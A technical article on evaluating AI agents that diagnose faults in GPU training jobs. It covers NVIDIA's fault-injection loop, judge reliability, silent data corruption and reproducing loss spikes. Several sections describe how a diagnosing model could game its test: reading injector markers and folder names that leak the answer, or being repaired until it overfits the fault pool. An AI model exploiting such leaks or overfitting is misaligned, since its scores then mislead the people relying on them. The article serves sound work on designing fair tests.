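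Suppose the fault is on rank 16 of a 32-rank job. The location mark is "rank" if the analysis names rank 16, and "server" if it names ranks 16 to 19, which share a server. A segment is a block of 32 ranks by default, and no job in the pool is larger than that, so a "segment" mark doesn't narrow down the location unless the tester chooses a smaller block.

NVIDIA gives no success rates for the loop. Its instructions include a table with four results, but this looks like a format sample, since it gives the location mark as "true", which is not a permitted value. The instructions also mention seven scores in one place and four in another, so it is unclear which marks a diagnosis must earn to pass.

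### Clues in the log

The training program must write a marker when it injects a fault, because the loop uses the marker to check that the job reached that point. The loop removes these markers from the log it gives to the judge, probably so that the judge can see what the ordinary log lines support. The judge already has the answer, so the removal can't be meant to keep it secret.

It matters more whether the diagnosing model sees the markers. NVIDIA's command gives the job's original log file to the log-analysis program, whose documentation mentions no filter. The code might still remove the markers before the model reads the log, but a tester should check the code before trusting any score.

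The folder names could also leak the answer. A folder called n2_GPU_SLEEP_r1_i5 holds the results of an experiment on two servers with a GPU_SLEEP fault on rank 1 at step 5. The name is part of the log file's path. It would also appear inside the log if the training program printed where it saves its checkpoints, as many programs do.

Other fault injectors leave similar traces. The Linux kernel documentation's *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure* describes a setting that makes the kernel log a line, with or without a call trace, for every injected fault. Setting it to zero stops the messages, but the tester loses a simple way to confirm that the fault occurred. It would be better to keep the messages in a file that the diagnosing model can't open.

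A tester can measure the effect of a leak by planting a false clue. For example, the fault could be on rank 1 while the marker and the folder name both point to rank 6. If the model identifies rank 6 as the source, it has been using the labels, and its earlier scores can't be trusted as a measure of diagnosis.

### Mistakes by the judge

NVIDIA's judge only has to compare a diagnosis with a known cause, which is much easier than finding the cause. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used language models for the harder task of finding the step where a group of AI agents went wrong. The system beat strong alternatives, but its accuracy was only a little over 20% on one set of logs and over 50% on another. These results are a good reason not to let a model decide the true cause of a recorded incident, but they provide little evidence about how well a judge works when it is given the cause.

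Ordinary code can award several of the marks without a model. It can compare the restart decision, which is a single word, with the expected one, and check whether the Flight Recorder analysis names the planted rank. Scoring the description of the fault requires judgement, and the 400-line limit could cause errors there. When a 32-rank job hangs, timeout messages from the healthy ranks could fill those lines and push out the evidence that the diagnosing model used.

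The loop sets the expected restart decision by fault type, so the answer key may be wrong for some experiments, and then even a perfect judge would give wrong marks. NVIDIA's examples imply STOP for a GPU error and RESTART for a hang. But a planted GPU error presumably leaves the GPU undamaged, so a restart would probably succeed, and a hang caused by a faulty branch in the code could return after every restart. The tester could check the expected decision for each experiment by restarting the job.

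Grading a run several times reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes the median of five judge scores for each completed run. In 27 of its 450 runs with faults, the judge rated the agent's use of tools very low but still accepted the answer as at least partly fulfilling the task. In 17 of those 27 runs, the agent had called no tools, so it could not have encountered a fault. A judge of diagnoses could similarly reward a lucky guess unless it also requires evidence from the log.

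People can check the judge by grading the same runs themselves. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators classified failures on a software engineering benchmark and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.929. The classification separates agent errors from test defects. NVIDIA's loop can produce a test defect when a job ends before the watchdog fires, because no Flight Recorder logs exist. The algorithm then has nothing to analyze, so a tester shouldn't count the result against it. With only 34 experiments, an engineer could grade them all by hand.

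### Repairing the program against its own test

After the scoring, the coding agent may change the rules and prompts of the log analysis, but not the Flight Recorder algorithm. It reruns the experiments that failed and continues until every experiment passes in two successive rounds of changes. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it can lead to overfitting, where a program gets better at the test without getting better at the task.

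The pool is easy to overfit because its faults are so alike. The planted fault is on rank 1 in 19 of the 34 experiments and on rank 0 in another nine. A program that always answered "rank 1" would be right 56% of the time without reading a log.

Some of the suggested repairs carry the same risk. If the program misclassifies a crash as a hang, NVIDIA recommends adding keyword patterns for SIGKILL, SEGFAULT and GPU_ERROR. GPU_ERROR is the injector's own name for a fault, so if the markers are visible, a search for it could find every planted GPU error. It would miss most real ones, because their logs are more likely to contain CUDA or an XID number. NVIDIA also suggests strengthening the rule that a communication timeout leads to a restart. That would improve the score on planted hangs, but a restart would be the wrong response to a programming error that recurs on every run.

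Rerunning only the failed experiments can also make useless repairs look successful. Suppose a program has an 80% chance of diagnosing each experiment correctly, and the repairs have no effect. It fails about seven of the 34 experiments in the first round. When the agent reruns those seven, one or two fail again, and after another rerun, probably none do. If the agent then ran all 34 again, about seven would fail, as in the first round.

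NVIDIA suggests varying the test in later rounds by injecting faults at steps 2 and 10 and trying two of the fault types on more servers. But the default pool includes all 12 fault types that the loop supports, so none remains unseen for a final test. A tester could exclude three types from the repair rounds, assign faults to random ranks, and run the excluded types once after the last repair. The final test should also include some healthy jobs, since the pool has none.

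### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Software testers have long faced a similar problem with mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate error, such as a reversed comparison. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) found that tests which detect more mutants also tend to detect more real bugs. But in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo et al., 2013), ordinary regression tests caught many of the injected faults, so those faults poorly represent the bugs that survive testing and reach users.

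The two results are compatible, because a mutant can help compare tests without resembling a production bug. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) makes this distinction and explains that resemblance depends on the change to the code, its location, the conditions that trigger it, its context, and the failure it causes. NVIDIA's faults differ in kind and location, but they all begin shortly after step 5, so the diagnosing model never has to search the log of a job that ran normally for two weeks before the fault began.

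The mix of faults also differs from what operators see. NVIDIA lists power and heat problems, uncorrectable memory errors and unstable network links among the causes of immediate crashes in real training, but the pool has no separate fault type for any of them. The pool has 12 hangs on the GPU and four in Python, whereas most of Meta's watchdog timeouts start on the CPU side, according to PyTorch. The pool also has no stragglers, although NVIDIA's *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery Tutorials* describes another injector that can cause a straggler followed by a hang.

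Basing planted faults on known bugs can make them more realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* describes an existing method, G-SWFIT, that derives its changes from defects found in the field, such as omitted calls and missing control flow. *IBIR* (2020) uses bug reports to guide the injection. The early return, which omits a call on a single rank, would be a good candidate for a training job.

Iannillo and colleagues tried to make the proportions realistic as well. They studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call external tools, rather than training clusters. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 57,240 threads by type of failure and by whether it was permanent, transient or intermittent. Most threads did not describe a failure, so the final proportions come from 13,824 reports.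 The most common combination, a permanent failure with an explicit error message, accounts for 65.6% of these reports. When they injected faults in these proportions, the agents' average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

These proportions describe what people report, which can differ greatly from what happens, because a user whose request fails once and then works has little reason to open an issue. Permanent failures make up 91.3% of the mix, and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that public issues overrepresent them. They call the result a stress profile and say it does not represent operational failure rates. They also consider it consistent with a study of 520 software faults from space missions, but only 61.4% of those faults were reliably reproducible.

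The classification could contain errors too. Two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for its persistence. It is unclear whether these figures measure agreement between the two researchers or between people and the model. Only agreement with the model would measure the model's errors.

Public issues about training software probably have the same bias, since an operator who replaces a faulty GPU seldom posts about it publicly. An operator's own incident records are a better source for the mix of faults, but they still need filtering, because an agent may never see the failures that simpler checks already handle. For example, if a script automatically restarts every killed process, killed processes should count for little in the agent's score.

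### Weighting the score

The following numbers are invented. Two agents are each tested on four fault types, with equal numbers of experiments per type. On the operator's cluster, half of the incidents that reach an agent are CPU-side hangs.

| Fault type | Share of real incidents | Agent A correct | Agent B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed process | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| GPU error | 20% | 90% | 70% |
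| GPU hang | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| CPU-side hang | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **80%** | **72.5%** |
| **Average weighted by share** | | **66%** | **75%** |

Agent A's weighted average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 66. Agent A scores higher on the uniform mix, but agent B would diagnose more of this operator's incidents.

The operator doesn't need exact frequencies to choose between the two agents. If the other three fault types keep their proportions to each other, agent B is better whenever CPU-side hangs make up more than about 35% of incidents. This helps because published frequencies can disagree widely, as the two ByteDance tables do about GPU memory errors. Testers should publish the score for each fault type so that every operator can apply its own weights.

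Each type also needs enough experiments. NVIDIA's pool has only one experiment each for OS_ABORT and six other types. If one of those types made up 40% of an operator's incidents, one lucky or unlucky diagnosis would change the weighted score by 40 percentage points. Running every type equally often and applying the weights afterwards is safer than running the rare types less.

Weights can't make up for fault types that are missing from the pool. If those types cause 30% of an operator's incidents, an agent that scores 75% on the rest could correctly diagnose anywhere from 52.5% to 82.5% of all incidents, depending on how well it handles the missing types.

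## Planting silent data corruption

None of the 12 fault types in NVIDIA's pool makes a GPU return a wrong number and keep running. Testers can plant this fault with a few lines of code that change a number in a running job, but making the change resemble a defective chip's error is harder. If the planted error is much larger than a real one, an agent will find it too easily.

### How a chip returns a wrong result

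GPU memory stores extra bits with the data as an error-correcting code, which can typically repair one wrong bit and detect two. The code doesn't check arithmetic, so if a faulty circuit calculates 2 × 3 as 7, the memory stores the 7 with a valid code.

*LLM-PRISM* (unrelated to the PrismLLM emulator) describes two ways a defect can silently corrupt data. A point in a circuit may be stuck at 0 or 1, or a signal may travel slightly too slowly, so the next part of the circuit reads its old value. Slow signals often cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages or inputs, so a chip can pass a health check and still make errors during training. Some of these defects date from manufacturing, and others develop as the chip wears out. Radiation can also flip a bit, but usually only once, whereas a defective chip keeps making errors until someone removes it.

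### Defective chips at Meta and Google

Large operators first described the problem in CPUs. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a CPU that sometimes calculated a file's size as 0. The software then skipped the file, and the error showed up later as missing data. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Meta has since tested hundreds of thousands of machines for silent errors.

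Meta tests machines for silent data corruption while they are out of production, and also runs very short "ripple" tests alongside live work. According to The Cyber Post, ripple tests found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. The out-of-production tests took six months to find the same ones, but also found others. Meta (2022) recommends using both.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines at Google. Google's *SiliFuzz* (2021) searches for such cores by generating unusual test programs, running them on many machines and comparing the answers.

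The rate for AI accelerators seems to be similar. Meta (2025) compares silent corruption in accelerators with an older rate of one radiation-induced fault per million devices, and ZenML, summarizing Meta's work, gives the new rate as about one per thousand. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 defective ones. Neither rate comes with a time period, so the comparison is only rough.

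A defective chip can also work correctly for a long time. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on accelerators already known to be defective. That is about one error every 1,100 hours, so an hour-long check would usually miss such a chip.

### Two flipped bits in bfloat16

Many training jobs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent sets the power of two, and the mantissa sets the digits. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

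2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

where E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers. For 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and M is 0. Flipping a single bit can have very different effects:

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
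| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5039 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 changes the exponent field E from 126 to 254, which raises the value to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the mantissa field M from 0 to 1, which raises the value by less than 1%.

Suppose the 0.5 is a gradient. Training programs monitor the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of all squared gradients. The square of 1.7 × 10^38 is too large for the usual 32-bit format, so the norm becomes infinite. Gradient clipping then multiplies every gradient by a fixed limit divided by the norm, and this factor is now zero. Altenbernd and Wiesner point out that in a data-parallel job this discards the work of every GPU for that step, while the optimizer continues in its previous direction. An engineer could see the infinite norm in the log, but might never notice a gradient of 0.5039,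 because it would change the norm by less than the ordinary variation between batches.

Flipping an exponent bit enlarges a value if the bit was 0 and shrinks it if the bit was 1. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a factor of 2^(2^j) for exponent bit *j*, counted from 0. Small numbers have more zeros in their high exponent bits, so flips are more likely to enlarge them. Most gradients are small, so Xia and colleagues scale them up before the backward pass to protect them.

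### From the circuit to the tensor

A tester can introduce corruption at several levels. The lowest is a software simulation of the chip's logic gates. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, fixed individual points in a simulated NVIDIA GPU at 0 or 1, ran short test programs, and compared the results with a fault-free simulation. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error. Simulating a whole training job this way is infeasible, because these short tests took over three million simulator-hours even with only two of the GPU's main processing blocks simulated.

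LLM-PRISM simulated faults in the circuits of an H100 and recorded over 6,000 error patterns. It then applied these patterns to the arrays in a real training job, setting which rank was faulty, which layer was affected and how often the error occurred.

Instruction-level injection corrupts a calculation while it runs on a real GPU. Altenbernd and Wiesner used NVIDIA's NVBit tool to flip a bit in the input of a matrix-multiply instruction and restore it immediately afterwards. The wrong result then spreads through the rest of the calculation as it would on a faulty GPU, but the tester has to guess which bit a defect would change.

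The simplest method flips bits in a tensor, the array that a layer produces. This runs at almost normal speed but does not simulate anything that happens inside the layer.

| Level | Example | What is realistic | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | Tung and colleagues | The spread of a defect through the circuit | Far too slow for training |
| Recorded error patterns | *LLM-PRISM* | The pattern of wrong values | The tester chooses the place and time |
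| Instruction | Altenbernd and Wiesner | The spread of an error through one calculation | The tester chooses the bit |
| Tensor | Xia and colleagues | The effect on later layers and steps | The tester chooses the wrong values |
| Defective machine | Ma and colleagues, described below | Everything | Such machines are rare and hard to control |

### Experiments with planted corruption

Altenbernd and Wiesner summarize an early large study, by He, Hutton and colleagues in 2023, as showing that intermittent faults in training accelerators can silently slow or damage learning. He, Hutton and colleagues proposed rolling training back to an earlier state whenever a gradient exceeded a set bound. Altenbernd and Wiesner object that gradients in language models can be extreme without any fault, so the bound would also cause unnecessary rollbacks.

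In their own experiments, on one L40S GPU, Altenbernd and Wiesner first flipped bits at every position. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. They then planted the same harmful exponent flip at different rates in a model with 60 million parameters. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with a fault in one in 100 steps, 4.77 with a fault in one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

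LLM-PRISM trained small GPT-2 models 7,664 times on 16 H100s. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) within 1% of normal. For the smaller model in bfloat16, 26.9% of runs crashed and only 6.3% finished with a changed perplexity. In FP16, another 16-bit format, a fault in every step barely changed the median perplexity (28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults), but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more.

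Xia and colleagues planted much denser corruption, flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 values on one rank in 1% of steps. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each piece of text, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in several other parts of the model caused larger spikes that faded. An agent that looks only for spikes would miss some of the most damaging faults.

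The studies differ on where corruption does the most harm. Altenbernd and Wiesner found the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, far more sensitive than the forward pass. In LLM-PRISM, errors in the forward pass were harmful, while errors in the weight gradients had little effect. LLM-PRISM attributes this partly to averaging, which divides one rank's error by 16 in a 16-GPU job. Altenbernd and Wiesner used one GPU, so averaging did not reduce their errors. Averaging can't make every error harmless, because 1.7 × 10^38 divided by 16 is still about 10^37.

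### Training on defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training program on both. All the healthy machines produced identical results, so the researchers could attribute any difference to the defect.

To measure errors in individual parts of the model, they replaced each result from the defective machine with the correct one before the next part began. Twelve machines made errors in this test. On the worst, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong in the forward pass. On another, the only errors were in the backward pass of the feed-forward layers, where about one value in 135 trillion was wrong.

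The effect on the gradients was small. Ma and colleagues measured the gradient error at each step, and on every machine it was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. When they let errors accumulate during pretraining, the models' parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machines, but the loss curves were nearly identical.

Fine-tuning was less predictable. Most models performed about as well as the one trained on the healthy machine, but some runs had loss spikes. On one machine the spike came near the end of the run, and the model's accuracy on a set of reading questions was zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. Amazon's *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on defective hardware, also found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

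ByteDance's study *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 23 defective GPUs from the company's production cluster. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

Some of these faults looked like programming errors. In one case, a GPU corrupted the bookkeeping that assigns text to experts, and the program later crashed because two arrays had different shapes, even though the code at the crash site was correct. In another, a wrong remainder in an integer division made the program read outside an array.

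### Are random flips a fair imitation?

The evidence from defects differs from simple random flips in several ways:

| | Simple random flips | Evidence from defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | One or a few changed bits | In Tung and colleagues' simulation, 51% of wrong values were zeros and 1% were NaN or infinite |
| Bits affected | All equally likely | Exponent bits change least often, and most changed values have several wrong bits |
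| Position in memory | Scattered | Repeating patterns |
| Timing | Independent of the workload | Bursts, quiet periods and dependence on the load |
| Operation | Often matrix multiplication or a layer's output | Also integer arithmetic and other operations |

Random bit flips probably produce too many enormous errors. If the values Xia and colleagues corrupted were in a 16-bit format, flipping four random bits in each would change the highest exponent bit in a quarter of them, or 25,000 values per faulty step. Some of the faults Altenbernd and Wiesner planted raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, whereas the error on Ma and colleagues' machines never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient.

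The location of planted faults also matters. Ma and colleagues tried to detect errors by adding checksums to matrix multiplications, but the method was unreliable. Altenbernd and Wiesner take this as a sign that the faults were outside the matrix-multiply circuits, although they planted their own faults only in those circuits. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the tensor cores, which multiply matrices.

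Investigating a real defect can also change how often it causes errors. One of Ma and colleagues' machines rarely made errors when they synchronized it after every part of the model, but produced wrong gradients in every step when they synchronized it less often. The extra synchronization had probably reduced the load on the chip. A planted flip would occur either way, so the test would not penalize an agent for adding so many checks that a real fault would disappear.

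Ma and colleagues studied only machines that had failed a test, so their sample may miss quieter defects. Tung and colleagues counted wrong values rather than faults, so faults that wipe out a large part of the output count for more. Their output memory also started at zero, so a skipped calculation left a zero. In a training job, the same fault might leave an old value.

Random bit flips are good enough to test whether an agent knows how to locate a bad GPU, but they are a poor guide to how often it would notice one. Replaying recorded error patterns is better, especially if the tester varies the timing and corrupts some integer operations. But even LLM-PRISM is weighted towards single-bit errors, and Tung and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LLM-PRISM, found that these are a minority.

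### A diagnosis task on four GPUs

The following example is invented. Four GPUs train identical copies of a small model, and GPU 2 corrupts its gradients in 20% of steps. At step 500 the gradient norm jumps from 2 to 40,000. Bad data or a programming error could also cause this, so the agent has to rule them out:

1. It restores the state before step 500 and repeats the step with the same data. The norm is now 2, so the data alone can't explain the jump.
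2. It gives all four GPUs the same batch and compares their gradients before the all-reduce. It repeats this 20 times. GPU 2 disagrees with the other three in four of the repeats.
3. It moves rank 2's process to another GPU. The errors stay with GPU 2, which points to the hardware. If they had moved with the process, the agent would suspect the software.
4. It removes GPU 2 and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the errors began.

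The comparison works only if healthy GPUs give exactly the same answer. Normally they may not, because rounding depends on the order of addition. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so 256 + 1 + 1 is 256, but 1 + 1 + 256 is 258. The agent therefore has to keep the random seeds, GPU kernels and order of communication the same. Zheng and colleagues found that doing so had no measurable effect on training speed at ByteDance.

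A test can plant corruption on a single GPU, and the agent may catch it by rerunning the computation and comparing the results, but a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer every time. With two GPUs, a disagreement shows that something is wrong, but the agent needs a trusted reference to tell which GPU is at fault. With three, it can take a majority vote. Using four or eight makes it less likely that the agent picks the faulty GPU by luck.

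ByteDance's SDCHunter follows a similar procedure on large jobs. It gives two copies of the model the same data and compares compact fingerprints of the values passed between pipeline stages. After finding the stage where the copies diverge, it replays the faulty step on that stage's group and on a healthy one to find the first operation whose results differ. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents.

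The number of repeats an agent needs to detect a fault depends on how often the fault appears. If it appears in 20% of repeats, 20 repeats have only a 1% chance of showing no error. If it appears in 1%, the agent needs about 300 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing an error. For ByteDance's defective GPUs, the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million. A planted fault that appears in one step in five therefore tests whether the agent follows the procedure, but not whether it would keep repeating long enough to find a rarer fault.

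The injector also has to behave like a defective chip during the investigation:

- It should follow the physical GPU rather than the rank number, or moving the process will point to the software.
- It should choose its errors independently of the training program's random seed. Otherwise, a deterministic rerun repeats the corruption exactly and makes it look like a code error.
- It should stay active during reruns. Altenbernd and Wiesner switched it off when they repeated a step, so their excellent recovery results don't show what happens when the repeated step is also faulty.

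The injector affects only the training program, so a separate hardware test would pass. This resembles many of ByteDance's cases, but the task would be unfair to an agent that reasonably trusted the test. The task should also include cases where the GPUs are healthy and the fault is a bad batch or a timing error in the code.

### Why a recording is weak evidence

An ordinary training log contains the loss and the gradient norm for the whole job. Both can look normal while a GPU is corrupting data, and when the norm jumps, the log doesn't show which rank caused it.

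Recording more data for each rank could help an agent identify one that may be faulty. Xia and colleagues, for example, measure how much values grow as they pass through parts of each layer, and compare each rank with the median of the others. But the ranks process different text, so an unusual value might come from the data. Recomputing the step with the same data would show whether it did, and Ma and colleagues think recomputation is probably the most reliable way to detect corruption.

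A tester could record reruns in advance and show them to the agent one at a time, whenever it asks for another. ByteDance once started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 were normal. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. If a test used these runs, an agent that stopped after run 4 might conclude that the problem had gone away. An agent that continued would have good reason to suspect the hardware, but it would need comparisons that aren't in the loss curves to find the faulty GPU.

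## Reproducing loss spikes at small scale

A training run can have loss spikes on perfectly healthy hardware. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of six language models, identifies spikes with the score

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is calculated over recent losses, and MAD is the median distance of those losses from it. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. By this definition, the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 376 spikes, including those in stretches of training that were discarded when the run returned to an earlier checkpoint.

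*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes directly studying instability in large runs as infeasible and reproduces the instability in small models instead. A tester can cause a loss spike in a small model in at least six ways, and each leaves different evidence.

### A learning rate that is too high

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the parameters. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows the danger of moving them too far, using a model with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2. Updates overshoot the minimum when the learning rate times (w₁² + w₂²) exceeds 2.

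With a learning rate of 0.2 and parameters starting at 4 and 0.3, the learning rate times the sum of the squared parameters is 3.2. The loss at successive steps is 0.02, 0.10, 0.47, 2.2, 8.6, 16.4 and 0.03. Each update overshoots until the parameters happen to land at about 0.6 and 1.3, where the same quantity is only 0.4 and training is stable again. Whether spikes in large runs work this way is still an open question.

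A tester can cause loss spikes in a small language model by raising the learning rate. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that a model with 162 million parameters tolerated a peak rate of 0.175 but never recovered from a spike at 0.21. A model with 404 million parameters failed at 0.175. Brief spikes also depended on the normalization layers, which keep values in a stable range. In five pairs of runs with matching random seeds, the loss spiked in every run where these layers had no learnable scale and in none where they had one. A tester can therefore leave out the learnable scale to produce brief spikes.

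### Growing logits and rounding errors

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Attention logits determine how much weight each piece of text gives to the others, and output logits determine the next token. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small models at high learning rates to reproduce two problems with logits previously seen in large models.

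Very large attention logits make each token attend to only one other. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every run whose attention logits passed 10,000 diverged. They used the trend across model sizes to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained one and confirmed it. They also rescaled the queries and keys in a 10-million-parameter model to set its attention logits directly. Its loss worsened when the logits reached around 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention or feed-forward layers. A tester could rescale queries and keys in the same way to inject this fault without changing the learning rate.

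The other problem, output logits drifting to very negative values late in training, appeared in a model with just 2.4 million parameters. The remedies used in large models, normalizing the queries and keys and adding a penalty called z-loss, also worked in small ones. But Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, and they exclude sudden spikes in a footnote.

Later work confirmed that output logits grow at high learning rates, but attributed the damage to rounding instead. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%, and so do 1,000 and 1,001. But bfloat16 numbers near 1,000 are four apart, so both logits round to 1,000 and both probabilities become 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the shared drift in the logits to Adam, the usual optimizer. The gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary,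 but the updates don't, because Adam scales each parameter's update separately.

To test the role of rounding, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.1. Models with an output layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first. Models that stored the layer's parameters in 32 bits but did its calculations in bfloat16 failed later. With a full 32-bit output layer, all five runs stayed stable even though their logits also grew. Before each failure, the difference between the bfloat16 logits and a 32-bit recalculation increased by orders of magnitude. An agent could repeat this comparison on saved checkpoints.

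### Stale optimizer statistics

Adam divides each update by the square root of *v*, a running average of squared gradients. At each step, the new *v* is β₂ times the old one plus (1 − β₂) times the squared gradient. Suppose a gradient has long been 1 and suddenly becomes 10. Twenty steps later, the update is about five times its normal size if β₂ is 0.999, because *v* has hardly caught up. If β₂ is 0.95, it is only 1.1 times the normal size. (Both figures assume that Adam averages the gradient itself with the usual β₁ of 0.9.)

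*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that in a model with 10 million parameters, *v*, Adam's running average of squared gradients, shrank by 0.1% per step before each of seven spikes and then jumped. That is about as fast as *v* can shrink with a β₂ of 0.999. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes. To trigger a spike at a chosen step, a tester could suddenly increase the batch size and learning rate together, which caused brief spikes in *COPUS* (2026).

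Loss spikes can still occur with a low β₂. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) reports prominent spikes in a 546-billion-parameter run that used a β₂ of 0.95.

### Bad data and PaLM's replay test

Random data is an easy fault to inject. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data of a small image classifier. The AI agent managing the optimizer was not told about them. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, about as much as they did with ordinary optimizers. The agent tried two other defences before it wrote a filter that held back batches with unusually high loss.

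Natural spikes rarely have such a simple cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 spikes according to *COPUS*, although Molybog and colleagues write of dozens. The PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. The model also did not spike when the team later trained it on the skipped batches, so those batches caused spikes only in combination with the earlier state of the model and optimizer.

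The *K2-Horizon* run came close to repeating the same batches from the same state, which the PaLM test did not do. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest model jumped from 0.9 to about 18. A loss monitor kept restarting the run from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed this point without a spike, but more spikes followed a few hundred steps later, so the rollback had not removed the underlying instability.

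Two other models in *K2-Horizon* trained on identical batches at every step. The 7-billion-parameter model had 403 spikes on its final path, and the 32-billion-parameter model had 100. The data alone can't explain this gap, but the models differed in learning rate as well as size.

A tester therefore can't take a "bad batch" from a published run and expect it to cause a spike in another model. To reuse a natural spike, the tester has to save the parameters, the optimizer state and the batch order, then restart the run several times to see how reliably the spike returns. The answer key should name the combination of batches and training state as the cause. For data to be the only cause, it has to be bad enough to raise the loss of any healthy model.

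### Code faults and their traces

A code fault can act through any of these routes, for instance by applying the wrong learning rate, but other code faults are separate from them. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 18 silent training errors from an existing collection and found that a test that checks only the model could not detect 15 of them. Those 15 included a training loop that never cleared old gradients and a data loader with faulty random seeds.

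Finding such a fault can require a long search. In *No Second Run* (2026), agents noticed unusual load balancing between experts in two trial runs. They searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings, and traced the problem to a changed load-balancing penalty and its effect on the optimizer. Many code faults cause no spike. *TTrace* (2025) warns that the loss and gradient norm of a faulty run can resemble those of a correct one.

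The traces below come partly from these experiments and partly from reasoning about how each fault works.

| Cause | How to plant it | Trace in the activations or optimizer | Trace in the loss and gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | Multiply the rate | Oversized updates | Both normal at the first wrong step, then both jump |
| Attention logits | Rescale queries and keys, or remove their normalization and raise the rate | Attention logits in the thousands | Loss diverges; the norm gives no specific sign |
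| Output logits and low precision | Train for a long time at a high rate with a bfloat16 output layer | Growing gap between bfloat16 and 32-bit logits | Late, lasting rise in loss |
| Stale statistics | Set β₂ to 0.999, or suddenly increase the batch size and rate | *v* shrinks or lags behind the gradients | Usually brief spikes in both |
| Bad data | Insert random tokens or labels | Normal until the first bad batch | Both jump at the first bad batch |
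| Old gradients never cleared | Delete the command that clears them | Past gradients in every update | The norm climbs if clipping is off |

The gradient norm gives little warning of a loss spike. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, it rose clearly only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that rise may have been part of the spike itself.

### Two runs with the same loss curve

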